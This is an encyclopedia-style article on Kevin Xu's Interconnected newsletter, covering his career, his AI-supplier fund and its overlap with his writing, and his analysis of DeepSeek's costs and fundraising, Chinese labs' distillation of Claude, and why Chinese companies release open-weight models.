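# Interconnected: Kevin Xu's newsletter on US-China technology and open-source AI

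## Kevin Xu and how the newsletter works

Interconnected is an email newsletter about technology, business and geopolitics, with much of its attention on the United States and China. Kevin Xu, a technology investor who once worked in the Obama administration, has written it since February 2020. Early posts dealt mostly with cloud computing, chips and software companies. Since the start of 2025 Xu has turned more and more to AI: the Chinese lab DeepSeek, the reasons Chinese companies give their models away, and American limits on selling chips to China. (Interconnects, by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, is a different newsletter with a confusingly similar name.)

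Xu also runs Interconnected Capital, a fund that buys shares in companies supplying the AI industry, so he and his investors have money in the market he writes about. Newspapers nonetheless quote him regularly, including, by his account, the New York Times, the Financial Times and The Economist.

### Career

Xu moved from China to Canada as a child, went to high school in California and studied international relations at Brown University. He is a citizen of both Canada and the United States. The fullest account of his working life is *Re-Introduction*, an Interconnected post from about mid-2023, where he divides his career into phases and links each to the posts that came out of it.

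Xu's first job after college was on Barack Obama's 2008 presidential campaign. He followed the campaign team to Washington and spent a few years at the Commerce Department and the White House, mostly on press and communications. Someone reading a short biography that mentions only "the White House" might instead assume he made technology policy there. Xu says those years gave him a feel for how Washington works and for the public mood. He traces several posts to that experience, including one on JEDI, the Pentagon cloud-computing contract that Amazon and Microsoft fought over, and one on the RESTRICT Act, a bill to limit Chinese technology in the United States. He also blames campaign work for the combative tone of some of his writing.

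Xu then studied law at Stanford while taking graduate-level computer science courses. After a failed attempt at a health insurance chatbot, he joined PingCAP, a company with offices in Beijing and California that develops TiDB, an open-source database. A case study of the company published by Kubernetes, another open-source project, gives his title as General Manager of Global Strategy and Operations. He built the teams outside China and looked for customers in new markets. Of all his jobs, this one probably bears most on what he writes about AI, because he was trying to win foreign users for a company with Chinese roots that published its code, several years before Chinese AI labs tried something similar.

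Xu then moved into investing as entrepreneur-in-residence at OSS Capital, a venture capital firm that backs open-source companies, according to the Opensource.com profile *Kevin Xu*. In May 2021 he became senior director for international expansion strategy at GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code, and he continued the newsletter on the side. His work there informed his posts on where the world's programmers are and what they want. He also learned there how little anyone can see of what happens to free code after its release. In Differential Understanding's *Sovereign AI, Open Source, and the Gulf's Big Bet*, a podcast interview from 30 December 2025, Xu recalled that GitHub had a rough idea of which countries and companies contributed most, but for privacy reasons never looked closely at individual contributors. Since even the code's host had only a rough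 idea, claims about how widely a downloadable AI model has spread, including Xu's, deserve some caution.

Xu's work shows a consistent bias in favour of founders and "operators", meaning people who run companies day to day, over journalists and analysts who have never done so. He admitted to this bias in *The New Interconnected, Zhang Yiming's Resignation* (Xu, 2021), the post that announced his GitHub job. The same post defends Zhang, the founder of TikTok's parent company ByteDance, against the theory that politics explained his resignation. Xu reads it as an introverted engineer deciding that he was not suited to managing 100,000 people. That explanation is plausible, but it is also the kind a former operator will think of first.

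### Format, price and readers

The first post came out on 23 February 2020 and was about how the coronavirus would affect remote work and shopping. Xu published twice a week for the next fifteen months, then cut back to once a week when he joined GitHub.

For more than three years he wrote every post in both English and Chinese, including those unrelated to China. He explained why in the May 2020 Interconnected post *Why Write a Bilingual English-Chinese Tech Blog*. He argued that American and Chinese readers distrust each other's sources, especially when the source is a faceless institution, and that a single named author who writes the same thing to both audiences at least gives them someone to hold responsible. His example was a post defending the video-call company Zoom. Some English-speaking readers were suspicious of it merely because a Chinese version existed, and a few of them dropped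 the suspicion after talking to him. One limit of his argument is that a lone author has nobody to overrule him.

Interconnected's *Building a Bilingual Newsletter* (2020) describes how Xu wrote the Chinese versions. He would bring the English draft to about 85% of its final state, run it through machine translation, and then rewrite the result. He could cut background on Chinese companies that American readers needed, and he turned jokes that didn't carry over into plain statements. He found that writing the Chinese version improved the English one, because he noticed vague passages when he had to put them into Chinese.

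Xu has since mostly stopped writing bilingual posts. In December 2024, in a second self-introduction on Interconnected, he attributed this to the workload, "probably some laziness" and how good AI translation had become. He still planned to write the occasional bilingual post. In its own description, the newsletter is still a weekly, bilingual publication.

Readers can subscribe for free or pay $100 a year; there is no monthly plan. Paying members get extra posts, portfolio reviews, early access to Xu's new projects and a link to book a one-to-one video call. An October 2022 profile, .blog's *blog Featured Site*, instead gives the price as $80 a month. Xu advertises an average of one post a week for free readers and one or two for members. The recent pace has been slower, as Interconnected's *Archive* lists 18 posts between 6 January and 26 June 2026, six of them for members only.

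As of December 2024, Xu reported more than 10,000 subscribers, including at least seven national governments and many institutional investors. "Hundreds" of them paid. At $100 each, that comes to tens of thousands of dollars a year, which suggests that subscriptions are not the main source of income. The only detailed breakdown of the readership is from 2020, when Xu reported in Interconnected's *Open Source, Open Stats, Open Development* that about 45% of web traffic came from the United States and 10% from China, and that founders and operators were the largest group of subscribers.

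Xu has also co-hosted the Model Majority Podcast, which is separate from Interconnected. He started it with Tony Nagatani, a friend from the 2008 campaign, in January 2017, on the day of Donald Trump's first inauguration. In an interview with Listen Notes, a podcast directory, Xu said its purpose was to get more Asian Americans into politics. It ran to at least 200 episodes, with guests such as state legislators, a mayor and a news anchor. People who have heard Xu discuss AI or China on a podcast have usually heard him as a guest on someone else's show, most often Jordan Schneider's ChinaTalk.

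### Terms that recur

Interconnected's website runs on Ghost, which is open-source software, meaning that anyone may read, use, change and share its code under a public licence. Xu wanted a button that would switch a post between English and Chinese. Because Ghost's code is open, he could hire a freelancer to add one. He paid less than $200 for the button, an archive page and some design fixes.

Xu, like most people in the industry, often says "open source" when he means open-weight. A model's weights, or parameters, are the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and they hold what the model has learned. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, but usually not the training data or the full training code. A lab may announce such a model before releasing its weights. When Xu discussed Kimi K3, a very large model from the Chinese lab Moonshot, on 22 July 2026, Moonshot had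 launched it the week before but had not yet released the weights.

A permissive licence allows almost any use, including commercial use. Xu's usual example is Qwen, the model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. In the Differential Understanding interview, he said that a business can build on Qwen without telling, paying or even crediting Alibaba. The point about credit is slightly overstated, because MIT and Apache 2.0, the two best-known permissive licences, both require anyone who passes the material on to keep the copyright and licence notices.

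Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. A lab might send a few hundred thousand questions to Anthropic's Claude, save the answers, and train its own smaller model to answer the same way. The lab doesn't need Claude's weights to do this. American AI companies want Washington to regulate distillation, according to Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* (2026).

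US export controls restrict the chips, chipmaking tools and other technology that companies may sell to China. The rules limit chip performance, so Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, designed weaker versions for Chinese buyers. It made the H800 after the 2022 limits and the H20 after the tighter 2023 limits.

### The fund

In his first investment letter, Interconnected's *Q3 2023* (2023), Xu described a "long-only" portfolio, meaning one that buys shares and waits for them to rise. It would hold the "picks and shovels" of the AI economy, a phrase from the gold rush, when selling tools to miners could be safer than mining. A year later he raised money from friends and readers for a new fund and started its performance record on 1 October 2024 (Xu, *Q3 2024*, 2024).

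The fund has few investors, and Xu keeps its size in dollars private. In Interconnected Capital's *2025 Annual Letter* (2026), he reported adding 18 outside investors in 2025 and closing the fund to most others. He is its largest shareholder and also earns performance fees, so he gains in both ways when the holdings rise. His stated goal is a return of 30% a year for 30 years.

Xu names the fund's holdings in his letters. The table combines the annual letter with the two that followed, Interconnected Capital's *Q1 2026 Performance Update* (2026) and *H1 2026 Performance Update* (2026).

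| Company | Business | 31 December 2025 | 31 March 2026 | 30 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nebius | Rents out AI computing | Shares | Shares | Shares |
| Intel | Processors | Shares | Shares | Shares |
| Ciena | Optical networking equipment | Shares | Shares | Shares |
| WeRide | Robotaxis | Shares | Shares | None |
| UiPath | Office-automation software | Shares | None | None |
| Applied Materials | Chipmaking machines | None | Shares | Shares and put options |
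| Ouster | Laser sensors | None | Shares | Shares |
| Arm | Chip designs | None | Shares | Put options only |

The fund's holdings and the newsletter's subjects overlap heavily. Six posts between February 2025 and February 2026 have Nebius in the title, and four of them are free to read. One free post, from 15 October 2025, calls the company "Europe's Hidden Sovereign AI Gem". By then Nebius was one of the fund's two largest holdings, and it and Intel had roughly doubled the fund's value in the previous three months. Judging by its title, a July 2025 post on Intel, "Lip-Bu Tan: the Tiger Dad Intel Needs", was admiring.

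The annual letter of 9 February 2026 shows how Xu's writing and trading fit together. In it he argued that demand was about to shift from GPUs, the chips that train AI models, towards CPUs, the general-purpose processors in ordinary servers. GPUs suit training, which repeats one kind of calculation at enormous scale, while CPUs suit AI agents, which do many different things, such as searching files, opening a browser or querying a database. He cited Intel's inability to keep up with orders as evidence, and the letter showed that he owned Intel. In April he told readers that early in the first quarter he had bought more Intel and started a position in Arm. Readers in February could therefore see that he had a financial interest in the argument, but not that he was adding to it at about that time.

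This is more disclosure than most fund managers offer. Xu has also admitted that only one of his three themes for 2025 worked out, and that a venture into software shares in early 2026 lost money. But he doesn't give position sizes, and he lists the companies in random order. He published the letters between 17 and 40 days after the dates they describe, and two of the 2025 letters, for the first and third quarters, are marked as paid posts in the archive. A reader asked under the July 2026 letter whether Xu announces trades when he makes them or only in these updates.

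In April Xu wrote that he had always been fond of Arm. By 30 June his fund listed no Arm shares, only put options, which gain value when a share price falls. Xu describes his puts as hedges, and these may well have protected his other chip holdings against a general slump. Even so, a fund that calls itself long-only held a position that would profit if Arm's shares fell, and readers learned of it on 22 July.

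It is harder to say how far these investments affect his views on AI policy. Xu does not invest in companies that make AI models, because he finds that market too confusing, so he has no direct stake in DeepSeek or OpenAI through the fund. But the suppliers he invests in gain when more people run AI. A company that downloads an open model needs computing power to run it, which Nebius rents out. Applied Materials has a more direct link to policy, since export controls cover the kind of machines it sells.

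In each case his financial interests could align with his opinions. His opinions on open source, at least, came first. Xu argued in Wired in August 2020 that American industry depended on open-source technology, three years before he published his first investment letter.

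## How Xu explains DeepSeek and other Chinese AI labs

Xu first explained DeepSeek on 3 January 2025. The company had just released V3, a language model that matched or beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o on a few major benchmarks in DeepSeek's own tests. Later that month it released R1, a model built on V3 that works through problems step by step before answering. American technology shares fell sharply on 27 January, and politicians began asking whether the United States was losing its lead in AI. Xu calls this shock the "DeepSeek moment".

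Xu thought DeepSeek was as unusual in China as in America. He attributed V3 to three features of the lab that hardly any competitor shared, and warned readers not to draw conclusions about other labs from DeepSeek's success.

### Three advantages

The first advantage was that DeepSeek had no business model. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had made his money with High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades by algorithm. In 2023 he looked for venture capital to pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Investors turned him down, so High-Flyer paid instead. The fund also supplied computing power from 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips it had bought for trading before US export controls began. According to Xu, DeepSeek's researchers could therefore just try out their ideas, while in nearly every other lab the research team has to compete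 for chips with the sales team, which wants them to serve paying customers.

DeepSeek also ran its own data centres, while at the time OpenAI relied on Microsoft's, Anthropic on Amazon's and the Chinese start-up 01.ai on Alibaba's. Xu acknowledged that renting from a cloud company saves researchers a lot of work. But every cloud works a little differently, and engineers who installed the servers themselves have a better idea of where they can save time.

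Xu argues that these two advantages produced the third, skill at getting more out of limited hardware. His argument also depends on a shortage of chips, because a lab with its own servers, no customers and unlimited chips would have little reason to rewrite its networking software. Xu mentions the shortage several times but doesn't count it as a separate cause.

His evidence came from DeepSeek's technical report on V3. One example was DualPipe, a method for dividing the work of training among chips. A model this large doesn't fit on one chip, so engineers split its layers among many, which pass results down the line. Chips further along sit idle until those results reach them. DualPipe feeds in batches of data from both ends at once and schedules the work so that chips calculate while data is still moving between them.

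Another example was the FP8 number format, which stores each number in a model in 8 bits instead of the usual 32 or 16. Xu compared this to keeping fewer decimal places. V3 has 671 billion parameters, which take up about 1.3 terabytes at 16 bits each and half that at 8. Rounding errors can build up over weeks of training and make the model worse, so DeepSeek used FP8 for much of the calculation and kept more precise formats for the sensitive parts.

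Xu's favourite example was about network traffic. Nvidia's servers of this generation usually hold eight chips, so DeepSeek's 2,048 chips would have filled 256 servers. A fast connection called NVLink joins the chips inside a server, and a slower one, InfiniBand, joins the servers. When thousands of chips swap partial results, they can clog the slower links and leave expensive chips idle. DeepSeek wrote software that balances the load between the two connections. Roughly, it sends data to another server once over InfiniBand, then distributes it among the chips there over NVLink.

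### What V3 cost

In the Interconnected post, Xu put the cost of training V3 at roughly $6 million in GPU-hours, each of which is one chip running for an hour. In its technical report, DeepSeek lists 2.788 million GPU-hours and assumes a rental price of $2 an hour, for a total of $5.576 million. On 2,048 H800 chips, that many GPU-hours would take about 57 days.

Xu added that Llama 3.1 405B, a comparable model from Meta, would have cost 11 times more. Meta's published figure for that model is 30.84 million GPU-hours, 11.1 times DeepSeek's. Xu's number is therefore right for chip time, but it is right for cost only if an hour on Meta's H100 chips costs the same as an hour on an H800.

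The engineering that Xu admired explains less of this gap than he suggests. V3 is a "mixture of experts", meaning that only part of the model works on any given piece of text. It uses about 37 billion of its parameters at a time, while Llama uses all 405 billion of its own, which is also about 11 times as many. Since the two companies trained on similar amounts of text, this difference in design accounts for nearly the whole gap. DualPipe and the networking software still mattered, because a mixture of experts sends a lot of data between chips and the H800 has slower links than the H100. They seem to have let DeepSeek get about as much useful calculation out of each hour of chip time as Meta did, on worse hardware.

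Nathan Lambert of Interconnects raised a different objection that same month. The $5.6 million covers only the final training run. Lambert guessed that the experiments leading up to it used two to four times as much computing as the run itself, and the salaries of the 139 technical authors listed in the technical report are a further expense. He estimated that running DeepSeek for a year cost closer to $500 million, or even more than $1 billion.

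The top of that range is doubtful. Lambert valued the lab's chips at over $1 billion, or $30,000 each, which implies it had more than 33,000. Chinese researchers and investors who met on 26 January 2025 thought DeepSeek had about 10,000 old A100s and perhaps 3,000 H800s, according to Geopolitechs' *An Informative Closed-Door Discussion on DeepSeek*. But Lambert was surely right that the lab cost far more than $6 million a year. Xu had written only about GPU-hours and never claimed otherwise.

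Lambert's estimate does matter for Xu's first advantage, because a lab without a business model could spend only what a hedge fund earned. Xu later reported that the fund, High-Flyer, made more than $700 million in profit in 2025. That would cover Lambert's lower figure but not his higher one. Lambert thought the big American technology companies were each spending around $10 billion a year on AI models.

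Some people at the January 2025 meeting therefore saw DeepSeek's finances differently. They considered quantitative trading, in a sense, its business model, and a very good one. In an interview, 暗涌Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), Liang had said that the large models were "not directly related to quants or finance". Both descriptions can be true, because DeepSeek didn't sell its models to traders but trading paid its bills. Xu's version explains why researchers had so much freedom, while the rival version better explains why that freedom might run out.

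### Investors arrive

In January 2026, a year after the DeepSeek moment, Xu conceded in Interconnected that DeepSeek's models were no longer the most capable open models, the cheapest, or the most open. But the lab still had no outside investors and no business model. Xu argued that, as a result, everyone inside wanted the same thing, which he called "its only enduring advantage".

One reason he gave was that nobody fought over chips, even though there were fewer of them. Another was that without a valuation or valuable stock options, there was less envy and less of a pecking order. He also doubted that more computing power always leads to better research, and quoted OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever's point that no experiment in the original paper on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used more than 64 chips. Xu joked that he would love to own a piece of DeepSeek,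 but said that if it ever let him or any other outsider invest, "what made DeepSeek DeepSeek would be ruined for good."

Three months later DeepSeek was talking to investors. According to Crossing River's *DeepSeek's Reported US$7–10 Billion Funding Round*, it first planned to raise only about $300 million, mainly to put a price on employees' stock options. This is a problem for Xu's second reason. Options are hard to value in a company that has never sold shares to outsiders, and DeepSeek had been losing important researchers to Tencent, ByteDance and Xiaomi. The lack of paper wealth may have kept the lab flat, but it also made people easier to hire away. Xu knew about this risk and had named one researcher who left for Xiaomi, but he seems to have underestimated it. Tech Buzz China's *DeepSeek’s Bet That Efficiency Can Compete With Scale* reported that by mid-May Liang was telling investors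 that keeping the team stable "matters more than money or resources".

ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4*, published after the lab released its next major model in April 2026, takes almost the opposite view from Xu's. It argues that Liang lost talent, and his lead over Chinese competitors, because he didn't build a business or find a large partner. It also quotes reporting by 36Kr, a Chinese technology news outlet, on a serious training failure in mid-2025. An insider told 36Kr that people at the lab had disagreed about the direction of training and that Liang's demands were hard to reconcile with the work. If that's accurate, DeepSeek had lost some of its internal agreement months before Xu praised it, and well before any investor arrived. Besides the lack of money, ChinaTalk blames the pressure on DeepSeek to prove that Chinese chips were good enough.

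Competition from abroad may have persuaded DeepSeek to raise money on a much larger scale. Yang, Liu and Osawa (2026) reported that the company did so because it was alarmed by Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model.

The first round closed in June at more than 50 billion yuan, or about $7.4 billion, and valued the company at over $50 billion. Liang put in 20 billion yuan, so outsiders supplied only about $4.4 billion. Tencent contributed 10 billion yuan and the battery maker CATL 5 billion, according to Sinocism (2026). The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* describes the unusual terms most investors had to accept. They put their money into a partnership that Liang manages, got no votes, and cannot sell for five years. The exception was a state-backed AI fund, which invested directly and kept its voting rights. It put in only 1 billion yuan, but its influence may not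 depend much on the size of its stake.

DeepSeek began a second funding round within weeks, then suspended it in July. Fan and Li (2026), in the Bloomberg story *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, attributed the suspension partly to Liang's annoyance that his remarks to the first investors had leaked. Bloomberg had not verified the leaked transcript. The round then resumed, and Gonzalez (2026), in *China’s AI leader DeepSeek raises $15B*, reported on 22 October that the company had increased its fundraising target twice.

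Official records in November supported this. Liu found in *DeepSeek千亿融资落地* (2026) that DeepSeek had increased its registered capital by about 21% and added one shareholder, a partnership with 31 new backers. Liang controls the partnership through a company of which he owns 99%. DeepSeek hasn't confirmed the amount it raised, but media reports put the round at 105.5 billion yuan and the company's value afterwards at 615.5 billion, which implies a stake of about 17%. The increase in registered capital implies about the same stake if the partnership took all of it.

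Xu doesn't seem to have devoted a post to this reversal. No title in Interconnected's list of posts between the June round and mid-November mentions DeepSeek's fundraising. He had considered the possibility early on, when he and Jordan Schneider speculated on a ChinaTalk podcast after R1 came out that a rich partner might tempt the lab.

Xu expected outside money to ruin DeepSeek because investors would demand a large return, which would push the lab into selling products, and sales would then compete with research for chips. The terms of the deals limit investors' power to press for that return. Most can't vote Liang out or sell quickly, and he told them that research would come before short-term profit. In *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding secures Liang Wenfeng’s grip*, Jiang and Chen likewise saw his decision to lead the June round as a way to keep control. Xu had dismissed clever governance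 of this kind in January because venture capitalists eventually expect a return, whatever the voting rules. He could still be right, since DeepSeek hired a chief financial officer in September and reportedly plans to list its shares in 2027.

The competition for chips, however, had started before the investors came. When DeepSeek released V4 in April, it told customers that a shortage of high-end chips limited how much use of the larger version it could support. Yang and colleagues put its annualised revenue at $400 million or more by July, and Liang told investors that most of it came from businesses, according to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*. In February 2025, DeepSeek had published a hypothetical calculation in which R1 brought in $562,027 on an average day, several times what it cost to run. This suggests that the company already had at least the beginnings of a business model.

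The other two advantages Xu saw in DeepSeek have lasted better than the one he called enduring. DeepSeek is building a large data centre in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, according to reports cited in Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026). Like V3, V4 came with new software that cuts the time chips spend waiting for each other. Neither advantage seems to depend on refusing investors, and DeepSeek probably needs them for the data centre.

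### Why some labs distil

DeepSeek's finances set it apart from other Chinese labs, but Xu groups it with several of them when he discusses distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Lambert's *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, published in Interconnects, quotes Anthropic's figures for each lab.

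| Lab | Exchanges with Claude | What Anthropic said the lab was after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, censorship-safe replies to sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by AI agents, coding, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by AI agents, tool use |

DeepSeek was the most famous of the three but accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges. Lambert called its share negligible and thought a small team was probably responsible. He took the other two more seriously, estimating that their exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The comparable set of training examples for Olmo 3, an open American model he worked on, had about 20 billion.

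Xu visited most of the leading Chinese labs that spring, including the three that Anthropic had accused (DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax), and published his explanation in Interconnected in June. He calls distilling a company's model against its wishes "adversarial distillation", and thinks labs do it because they are short of good data. The three accused labs are independent, whereas the AI teams at Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Xiaomi can draw on data from the rest of their companies, just as Google's can use YouTube. Xu therefore objected to the idea that China as a whole gets ahead by distilling.

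He also rejected the common belief that China's large population and lack of privacy give it a data advantage, though he granted that it might have one in manufacturing. Frontier models learn mostly from the internet and skilled office work, and American labs pay companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor millions of dollars for examples that programmers and consultants have written or checked. Xu found no comparable industry in China. One team told him it had tried Chinese suppliers and given up because the quality was poor.

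This is some of Xu's most useful reporting, though it is based on one trip and on what the labs chose to tell visitors. It fits what participants in the January 2025 meeting had heard, that DeepSeek took data labelling very seriously and that Liang labelled some examples himself. A lab that can't buy good data might well make its own, which could also help explain why DeepSeek took so little from Claude.

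Xu concluded that blocking distillation wouldn't keep China behind for long. It would hurt the independent labs for a while but barely affect the big companies. Meanwhile, demand would create a Chinese data industry, since labelling data is a low-margin business that is easy to enter.

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation, The Next Web reported that month. The list included DeepSeek and Moonshot, but also Alibaba, one of Xu's examples of a company with plenty of data. This weakens his explanation, which was appealing partly because all the labs accused earlier were independent. However, Xu had written that the big companies might distil too, and that Anthropic simply hadn't caught them. The accusation also doesn't show how much Alibaba relied on distillation.

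The argument already had a weak point. Xu wrote that labs use distillation mainly to get reasoning traces, the written-out steps by which a model reaches an answer. Alibaba's shopping records and ByteDance's videos don't contain those, so a company can have an enormous amount of data and still lack the kind that teaches a model to write software.

Lambert's explanation fits Alibaba better. He described distillation as a shortcut to computing power. A lab with enough chips can have its own models generate and filter practice material. A lab that has money but can't buy enough chips can pay for another company's model to do that work. Export controls limit the supply of Nvidia chips to both Alibaba and Moonshot, so by Lambert's explanation both have a reason to distil. The two shortages probably reinforce each other, but only Xu's explanation implies that big companies should need distillation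 much less.

Xu also claimed that a student model "can never be more capable than the teacher model", which is wrong as a general rule. Lambert gave a counterexample from Anthropic's own models. The mid-sized Claude Sonnet was at one point ahead of the larger Claude Opus, and Lambert believes Anthropic had distilled Sonnet from versions of Opus. A student can surpass its teacher through ordinary training methods. If a teacher solves a hard problem six times out of ten, a lab can discard the four wrong answers and train the student only on the six right ones. The lab can then train the student on problems with checkable answers, which Lambert noted is now a large part of training and requires the model's own attempts.

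A weaker version of the claim is more plausible. Participants in the January 2025 meeting warned that distillation makes a model's answers less varied and could limit how good it eventually becomes, and that a lab that only copies may be unprepared when methods change. Xu partly withdrew the stronger claim in his next sentence, writing that hardworking students do overtake their teachers because people are still the ones building AI. But he had also relied on it when he suggested to Lambert that America might do well to let some distillation happen, since copying would keep a competitor behind. That policy is much riskier if students can overtake their teachers.

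## Why Chinese companies publish their models, and whether to restrict them

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, the three labs that Anthropic accused in February 2026 of distilling Claude, let anyone download most of their models. Many people in Washington think this is part of a government plan to make other countries depend on Chinese AI. Xu thinks the labs inherited the practice from Chinese programmers, who had spent about two decades using open-source software and then publishing their own.

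He makes this case in *Chinese Open Source: A Definitive History*, a long Interconnected post from March 2026. Two of his former employers, PingCAP and GitHub, feature prominently in it, as does a start-up he once advised. He discloses these ties, but he still credits people like himself with the important work and describes officials as getting involved late.

### From Alibaba to DeepSeek

By 2008 Alibaba was the largest database customer in Asia. It ran on IBM servers, Oracle databases and EMC storage, which were expensive and couldn't keep up with the growth of its shopping site, Taobao. Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, hired Wang Jian from Microsoft's research lab in China and gave him 1 billion yuan a year to replace all three suppliers. Over five years the company moved to ordinary servers and its own version of MySQL, an open-source database. Xu doesn't think nationalism had much to do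 with the move, because Oracle had owned MySQL since 2010.

At this stage Chinese companies mostly took code from others. Publishing code well requires different skills, such as writing documentation that foreigners can read and reviewing strangers' work politely. Xu credits Kaiyuanshe ("Open Source Society"), a volunteer group founded in October 2014, with much of the teaching of these skills. It admits only individuals so that no company controls it. He thinks the DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi teams are skilled at licensing their models and dealing with users because of years of this work.

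Xu's account is weakest here. He wonders whether Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, ever attended a Kaiyuanshe webinar, but doesn't answer the question. Yang earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and could have learned the same habits there.

The evidence about start-ups is better. In the mid-2010s, a few thousand "stars" on GitHub, which work like bookmarks, could bring a Chinese project a few million dollars from investors. PingCAP, founded in 2015, published the code for its database, TiDB, and grew quickly. Alibaba's finance affiliate, Ant, had a rival database called OceanBase that broke a world speed record in 2019, but its code was closed and few outsiders used it. Ant spun it off in 2020, and OceanBase published its code the next year to compete with PingCAP, a smaller company that was winning customers with its open database.

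Huawei had a more urgent reason. On 15 May 2019 the US Commerce Department put it on a trade blacklist, which cut it off from Google's Android ecosystem and American chips. Over the next 16 months Huawei published a server operating system, a database, a framework for building AI and a mobile operating system. A replacement for Android is of little use unless other companies write software for it, so Huawei needed outsiders to join in.

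Xu concludes that "the bureaucrats followed the code and the community" in taking up open source. Made in China 2025, the country's best-known industrial plan, didn't mention open source when it was published in 2015. Xu dates the government's embrace of it to 2021, when the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology mentioned open source 27 times in a five-year plan. The ministry wanted two or three Chinese open-source communities with global influence by 2025.

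The AI lab DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, then published a new piece of its software every day for a week. Xu saw this as a textbook open-source launch.

Xu has given conflicting accounts of whether DeepSeek was first with a permissive licence. In *No Business Model*, from January 2026, he described V3 and R1 as the first such models, with Alibaba's Qwen following, but in the March history he put Qwen earlier. The March version is right, since Alibaba published a Qwen reasoning model under Apache 2.0 in November 2024, before V3 came out, according to *The Fab visualizations*. The correction slightly helps his larger argument, because it means a company with a cloud business to promote adopted a permissive licence before the idealists at DeepSeek did.

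### Did the government plan it?

Ngor Luong, an analyst at the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, published a very different account in the same month. One part of *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) is headed "State-Directed Open AI". Xu's history omits two earlier examples of state support for open source. The Chinese Academy of Sciences launched Red Flag Linux, a state-funded replacement for Windows, in the early 2000s, and China's 2017 AI plan encouraged open-source platforms four years before the document that Xu treats as the turning point.

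OSW, a think tank in Warsaw, also puts the start earlier. Its *Open code, closed system* dates the leadership's interest to 2015 and the first plan to 2016, and says the central government told large technology companies to develop open-source software together for military use. OSW agrees with Xu that the 2021 plan was the first with concrete measures, but it traces China's first generation of open-source enthusiasts to a Chinese version of Linux from 1999. That version was probably Red Flag, a state project, which would mean the state helped create the community that officials supposedly followed.

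Xu's chronology is therefore too simple, though the record of these projects supports him more. The 1999 system failed to replace American software on any large scale. In 2020 the ministry chose Gitee as China's alternative to GitHub, but according to Xu, companies dutifully copied their code there while most of the work stayed on GitHub. The state had long wanted an open-source industry, but it seems to have got one mainly where companies had their own reasons to build it.

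The labs also seem to be acting more out of business interest than obedience to the state. Moonshot's first model was closed. ByteDance was still resisting openness in mid-2025, and Alibaba has tried offering its most advanced Qwen model only through its own cloud. Luong counted 337 Chinese open models by 2025, up from 32 in 2022, and connected the growth with state support. But ChatGPT's release in 2022 started a rush everywhere, and the American count nearly tripled over the same period, to 622. Luong also wrote that whether China chose openness or was forced into it "is an open question".

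Xu himself had given the state a larger role in June 2025. In Interconnected's *China's Structural Advantage in Open Source AI* he described three advantages: expertise, data, and open source as the default. Academics publish their work as a matter of course, and Chinese AI labs have close ties to universities. Leading universities expect researchers to show practical results before promotion, and Zhejiang University, where DeepSeek's founder studied, sends them to work in companies it has invested in. Xu called this "a top-down push". (The data advantage fits badly with his later reporting on the labs.)

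That post draws on Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-founder of the software company Databricks. As Xu reports it, Stoica argues that the leading American labs duplicate each other's work. They do more or less the same thing in isolation, so knowledge moves between them mainly when one hires another's staff. Open labs share "artifacts", reusable pieces such as model weights or a library that speeds up training, so everyone can see which problems are already solved and work on the rest. Xu added that he suspected much of the $365 billion that six American companies were expected to spend on data centres in 2025 was redundant. That goes further than Stoica's argument, because companies also need data centres to serve customers, whether the model is open or closed.

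In November 2026 the House Select Committee on China and the House Homeland Security Committee took a much harder line than Luong. Their joint report, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), calls open-weight distribution a deliberate strategy, backed by state policy and capital, to expand global dependence. Xu's history can't refute this, because a government can adopt a practice it didn't start. Beijing has plainly done so since 2025. By Xu's own account, the premier promised in March 2026 to keep developing open-source communities under the next five-year plan. But the history does show that the labs would have reasons to publish their models even if Beijing lost interest.

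### How a free model can pay

One reason Chinese companies publish their models is to reach customers abroad, since growth at home is slow. Foreign customers are wary of Chinese products, but a free download lets programmers judge a model before deciding whether to trust the company. Moonshot began publishing its model weights after its first model, which was closed, attracted little interest. American programmers gradually adopted later versions as a cheap way to write code.

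A lab can also charge for running a model it gives away. Kimi K3, which Moonshot launched in July 2026, takes up 1.56 terabytes, more than twice the memory of a server with eight Nvidia H100 chips. Few users own enough hardware to run it, so most will pay someone to host it. Labs can also sell hosting for other people's free software. When OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that is hard to set up, became popular in early 2026, Moonshot and MiniMax were among the first to sell a ready-made version.

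Openness also helps with hiring, because many engineers like to work where the public can see what they have built. Luong found that widely downloaded models had helped Moonshot and MiniMax attract staff and capital.

Publishing a model can also hurt competitors. Xu described this tactic in June 2023, in *Meta Wants to Make AI "Moatless"*. Meta had just released Llama, and its models were probably worse than those of OpenAI and Google. But if developers could get the third- or fourth-best model free, they would pay less for the best one. Meta had done something similar around 2011, when it published its data-centre designs. Suppliers had to build to the common design and lost some of their power over prices. Google used the same tactic against Amazon's cloud business with Kubernetes, and against Apple with Android.

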